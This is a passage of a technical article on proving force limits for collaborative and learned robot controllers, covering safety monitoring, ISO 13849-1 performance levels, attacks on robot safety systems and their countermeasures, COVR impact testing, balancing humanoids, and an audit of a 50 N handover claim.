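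Most collaborative arms rely on safety-rated monitoring, which typically uses two independent channels so that a single fault cannot disable it. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes a force-limiting function that continuously calculates how much torque each joint may produce without exceeding a set force at the tool or elbow. Other functions limit speed, momentum and power. The tolerances are 25 N for force, 50 mm/s for tool speed and 3 kg·m/s for momentum, which are large for a 50 N claim. In the handover claim, the gripper may move at only 48 mm/s, and with a reflected mass of 4.3 kg its momentum is about 0.2 kg·m/s. Both values are smaller than the corresponding tolerances.

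Force monitoring also reacts late. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* warns that the real force will exceed the set value before the arm stops, and that the excess grows with speed. It adds that the force estimate can be wrong near singularities (postures such as a fully stretched arm) and that force monitoring cannot be the main protection in a collision. For the same reason, DGUV considers safe speed monitoring normally necessary as well.

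When a monitor detects a violation, it triggers a stop. For an older generation of arms, Universal Robots (2018) gives a realistic maximum stopping time of about 300 milliseconds for the UR3 and 400 for the UR5 and UR10. The worst case is 1,250 milliseconds, if all joint monitoring fails at once while the arm is at full speed. A slow arm stops sooner, but the force on a trapped hand peaks after about 12 milliseconds.

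Safe torque off blocks the current to the motors, usually within milliseconds. The arm keeps moving until friction or the brakes stop it. The brakes then hold it in place, even if a hand is underneath.

| Limit | What it bounds | How fast it acts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor size | The highest torque the joint can produce | Always present | Momentum, posture |
| Current limit | Motor torque, apart from errors in the torque constant | About 1 ms | Momentum, gearbox friction |
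| Slip clutch | Torque through the joint in either direction | At once | Momentum of the links beyond it |
| Force monitoring | Joint torque or estimated force | After detection and a stop, up to 300–400 ms | The first peak |
| Speed monitoring | Speed before contact | The same, if a stop is necessary | Sustained pressing |
| Safe torque off | Motor torque, which falls to zero | Milliseconds, but the arm stops later | Momentum, gravity, clamping by the brakes |

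Some robots switch to stricter limits when a scanner detects a person. On Universal Robots' arms, the switch can take up to 500 milliseconds after the signal. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the scanner has to detect people farther away.

These limits may not cover the gripper. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the arm's safety system does not protect the gripper or monitor how it works. The arm's sensors also detect a pinched finger poorly. If two gripper fingers squeeze it with 100 N from opposite sides, the forces cancel at the wrist, and a force sensor there reads zero. A claim about the handover therefore needs a separate limit on the gripper's closing force, for instance through a small motor or a current limit.

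### What performance level d covers

Safety engineers grade monitoring functions by ISO 13849-1. According to IDEC, a maker of safety components, the standard defines a performance level as the ability of a control system's parts to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists five levels, from a (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour) to e (10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷). Level d covers 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶.

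DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) reports that the standard now calls PFH the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, though many documents call it a probability. A dangerous failure is a fault that prevents the safety function from working when needed, such as a relay that sticks and keeps the motors powered. Engineers calculate the PFH from component failure data and the share of faults that the system detects itself, not from measured contact forces. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) gives a more precise method based on Markov models, which represent how a system moves between working and faulty states.

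Universal Robots gives a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each of its safety functions, which is less than one dangerous failure in 5.6 million hours. An arm that meets this rating could still exceed 50 N in every impact, because someone set the limit to 150 N or because the force peaked before the arm stopped. Neither case counts as a dangerous failure, since the safety function worked as designed.

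At 100 handovers an hour, the probabilistic handover claim permits one excessive contact every ten hours, a rate more than 500,000 times the PFH. Quoting the PFH as the robot's chance of pressing too hard therefore understates the permitted risk by that factor.

If a function depends on several devices, their failure rates add up. Suppose the camera system that detects the hand has 6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the safety controller that processes the signal has 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the arm has 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 1.08 × 10⁻⁶, which is level c, although each device alone is in the range for level d.

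DGUV also reports that the 2023 edition requires designers to specify a permitted response time, from the triggering event to the safe state. For a claim about force limits, this time matters more than the performance level. The edition's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so it offers little guidance to an engineer who wants to use a learned network, such as a person detector, in the safety function. The standard doesn't cover IT security either.

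### What survives an attack

A failure rate describes random faults, but an attacker can choose the worst moment and the worst setting, so neither a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) nor a confidence figure from trials covers an attack.

Attackers can also target a robot's safety system. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes a demonstration on an industrial transport robot with poor security settings. The attackers could replace the program in its safety controller, after which the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. They could have used the same weakness to disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the weakness.

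*Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) reports simulated attacks on installations that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software. The attackers used known flaws to take over a robot controller, then reached the rest of the network through it. The paper concludes that users can hardly guarantee security without additional measures. Fixes may now exist for many of these flaws, but *From bits to atoms* (2026) still treats compromised controllers as especially dangerous because they alter the robot's motion directly and bypass its high-level reasoning.

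The table shows which guarantees still hold if an attacker changes only one thing. It is derived from the assumptions behind each guarantee. None of the documented cases above involves replaced network weights.

| What the attacker changes | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Policy inputs, such as camera images | Closed-loop proofs, trial results | Bounds on the network's output, if the altered input lies in the verified set; the torque clamp; a filter with its own sensors |
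| Network weights | All proofs about the network, trial results | The torque clamp, the filter, hardware limits |
| Force or pose readings | Closed-loop proofs; filters and force clamps that use the reading | A fixed torque clamp, the current limit, a slip clutch |
| Limit parameters | Every limit that uses the altered value | Fixed factory limits, motor size, a slip clutch |
| Drive firmware | Proofs that rely on commanded torque or speed, and the drive's own current limit | Motor size, a slip clutch, and safe torque off if a separate circuit triggers it |

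A safety filter can protect against replaced policy weights only if the attacker cannot also alter the filter. If the filter and the policy run on the same poorly protected computer, one intrusion could alter both. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) describes another attack, in which the attacker changes a command after the safety check but before the robot executes it. The last check should therefore be as close to the motors as possible.

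Changed parameters are hard to notice because the software keeps working normally. If someone quadruples a filter's energy threshold, the peak force doubles, and the filter still works correctly but with the wrong threshold. An operator who is tired of stoppages may make such a change. A tight force limit that halts work many times a shift gives people a motive to defeat it, and the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat safety functions. On Universal Robots' arms, users cannot access the internal joint torque limit, but they can disable a separate limit on clamping by the wrist.

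An attack may not require intrusion. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used ordinary task requests to steer a humanoid robot into states where its safety filter could no longer prevent a collision.

*From bits to atoms* recommends authenticated and redundant sensors, consistency checks between different kinds of sensor, and a safety filter just before the motors. For a learned controller, it is also sensible to compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and limit parameters with that of the approved version each time the controller starts. This check detects replaced files but not falsified sensor readings.

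### Testing the arm before use

An acceptance test checks the complete robot against its limits before people work with it. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), a protocol from a European research project, describes how to test contact with a body part that can move away. With additions for a learned controller, the procedure is as follows:

1. List every hazardous contact from the risk assessment, with the body part, the point on the robot, the tool and the workpiece. Record a reason for each combination left out.
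2. For each contact, find the posture and speed that produce the highest force.
3. Install the final tool, program and safety settings, and switch off every protective measure that is not safety-rated.
4. Mount a measuring device at the contact point, at right angles to the motion, with a spring and pad that match the body part. For a hand, the spring has a stiffness of 75 N/mm.
5. Drive the arm into the device three times at full test speed, and record force and pressure.
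6. Compare the highest values with the limits. If any value is too high, change the speed or the settings and start again.
7. Store a copy of the approved program, lock the controller, and repeat the tests after any change.

The second step is harder for a learned policy than for a programmed robot. Under COVR, the tester looks for the most likely point of impact along the robot's path, but a policy may take a different path in every run. The engineer can instead calculate the reflected mass over all permitted postures and find the combination of mass, speed and motor push with the highest predicted force. The engineer then uses a scripted motion to bring the arm to the corresponding posture at that speed.

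The third step excludes much of what makes a learned controller gentle. Learned behavior, such as slowing down near a hand, is not safety-rated, and neither is an energy filter in ordinary software. If the robot has no safety function that limits contact energy, COVR requires a test at the robot's maximum speed, even if the task never uses that speed.

The measuring device can also distort the result. COVR requires the device's support to be at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, which means 1,500 N/mm for a hand test, because a softer support yields and lowers the measured force. COVR's protocol filters the force signal at 200 Hz, while DGUV's guide uses 100 Hz, so a report should state which filter the testers used.

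A free hand recoils, but the device stands on a rigid frame. COVR therefore multiplies the measured peak force F by a reduction factor:

R = √(m_H / (m_H + (2/π) · F · t_p / v))

Here m_H is the mass of the body part, t_p is the time from first touch to the peak, and v is the robot's speed. The last term estimates the robot's reflected mass, m_R. If the force rises like the first quarter of a sine wave, its impulse up to the peak is (2/π)Ft_p, which equals the momentum m_R v that the robot loses. With the correct mass, R equals the ratio between the earlier formulas for a free and a trapped hand.

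If the motors push during the impact, the formula includes their impulse in the robot's momentum. With the values from the handover claim (a mass of 4.3 kg, a closing speed of 68 mm/s and a motor push of 10 N), the force peaks at 50 N after 13.8 milliseconds, and the formula gives a mass of 6.5 kg instead of 4.3 kg. For a 5 kg hand, this lowers R from 0.73 to 0.66, so the converted force is 10% too low. In the protocol's example, the formula gives a robot mass of 81 to 101 kg. Motors that keep pushing would explain such figures better than the moving mass of a light arm. Calculating the reflected mass from the arm's inertia is safer.

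The value of m_H matters even more. COVR lists 5 kg for a hand, far more than the 0.6 kg in the earlier free-contact calculations. With a robot mass of 4.3 kg, a measured force of 100 N becomes 73 N if m_H is 5 kg and 35 N if it is 0.6 kg, so the choice decides whether the robot passes a 50 N limit. The higher mass is more cautious and is close to the 5.6 kg of a whole arm with a stiff wrist. COVR also rounds R to one decimal place, but an engineer with a hard limit should round R up.

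For clamped contact, the rigid frame already represents the table behind the hand, so the reduction factor does not apply. The recording must continue past the first 0.5 seconds to capture sustained pressing. The engineer should also test the gripper's closing force and any place where the arm's links could trap a finger.

Three repetitions show whether one motion gives similar forces each time, but three tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 63%, with 95% confidence. COVR also specifies an hour of warm-up, so some tests should start with a cold arm.

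A manufacturer's default settings do not replace these tests. Techman Robot derived its default speed limits from impacts at half the arm's reach, with tools that weighed 0.67 or 0.12 kg. A heavier gripper or a different posture can produce more force at the same speed.

COVR requires a new validation after any change to the program, which includes retraining a learned controller. Scripted impacts at the safety-rated limits remain informative after an update because the network does not affect their forces.

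### Robots that must balance

Most of these protections end by cutting power, which can make a balancing robot fall on someone. Mint reports that some humanoid robots weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg) and that one made by Neura Robotics weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). Assuming the Neura robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall would release about 700 joules. That is more than 400 times the 1.6-joule limit for blunt contact with the chest, although a person underneath would absorb only part of it. The robot is designed to try to regain its balance and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself. Other companies avoid the problem by using a heavy wheeled base.

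BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards do not fully cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. The standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO is therefore developing ISO 25785-1 for these robots.

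ISO 25785-1, the safety standard for balancing industrial mobile robots, is not finished. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under consultation. The draft covers the robot itself and excludes places open to the public, and a later second part will cover complete applications. The draft still needs an ISO-wide vote and final approval, according to the process that Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved and aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. Until then, the manufacturer of a balancing robot has to justify its own safe state and cannot claim compliance with ISO 25785-1.

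### One claim, line by line

Suppose a supplier sells a handover robot with the claim that it "never presses on a hand with more than 50 N". The supplier supports this claim with the statements below.

| Statement | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy never commands more than 5 N·m at any joint within 50 mm of the hand | Proved | A sound verifier covered every input in the stated range, with a margin for rounding |
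| The filter never passes a gripper speed above 48 mm/s | Proved | This holds for the commanded speed, whatever the policy requests |
| The arm moves at the commanded speed | Assumed | The supplier gives no maximum tracking error |
| The reflected mass is at most 4.3 kg | Measured | The supplier identified the arm's inertia with the gripper attached |
| The hand has a stiffness of at most 75 N/mm and moves at no more than 20 mm/s | Assumed | The stiffness comes from a guide, and nothing stops a person from moving faster |
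| The motors push with at most 10 N | Missing | No calculation connects 5 N·m per joint to this force |
| Force monitoring at performance level d prevents higher forces | Missing | The level concerns failures of the monitoring, and the supplier states neither its setting nor its response time |
| Three impacts on a 75 N/mm device peaked at 46 N | Measured | This covers one posture and a warm arm |
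| In 500 handovers with 20 people, no force exceeded 12 N | Measured | For new people, the bound on the share who would experience excess force is 14% |
| The gripper cannot crush a finger | Missing | There is no limit on its closing force |
| The robot runs the approved weights, settings and firmware | Assumed | Nothing checks them at start-up |
| The claim stays valid after monthly policy updates | Missing | The filter's proof survives an update, but the 5 N·m proof and the handover results do not |

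Failing to calculate how hard the motors can push is enough to invalidate the claim. In the two-link arm from the section on torque bounds, 5 N·m at each joint can produce 28 N at the tip when the elbow is at a right angle. With this push and a closing speed of 68 mm/s, the peak force on a trapped hand is 76 N. The three impact tests could miss this because they did not make the motors push as hard as the proof allows.

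Slowing the gripper would not make the claim true either, because a sudden 28 N push peaks at 56 N even from rest. The supplier has to lower both torque limits to about 1.8 N·m in that posture, and further as the elbow straightens.
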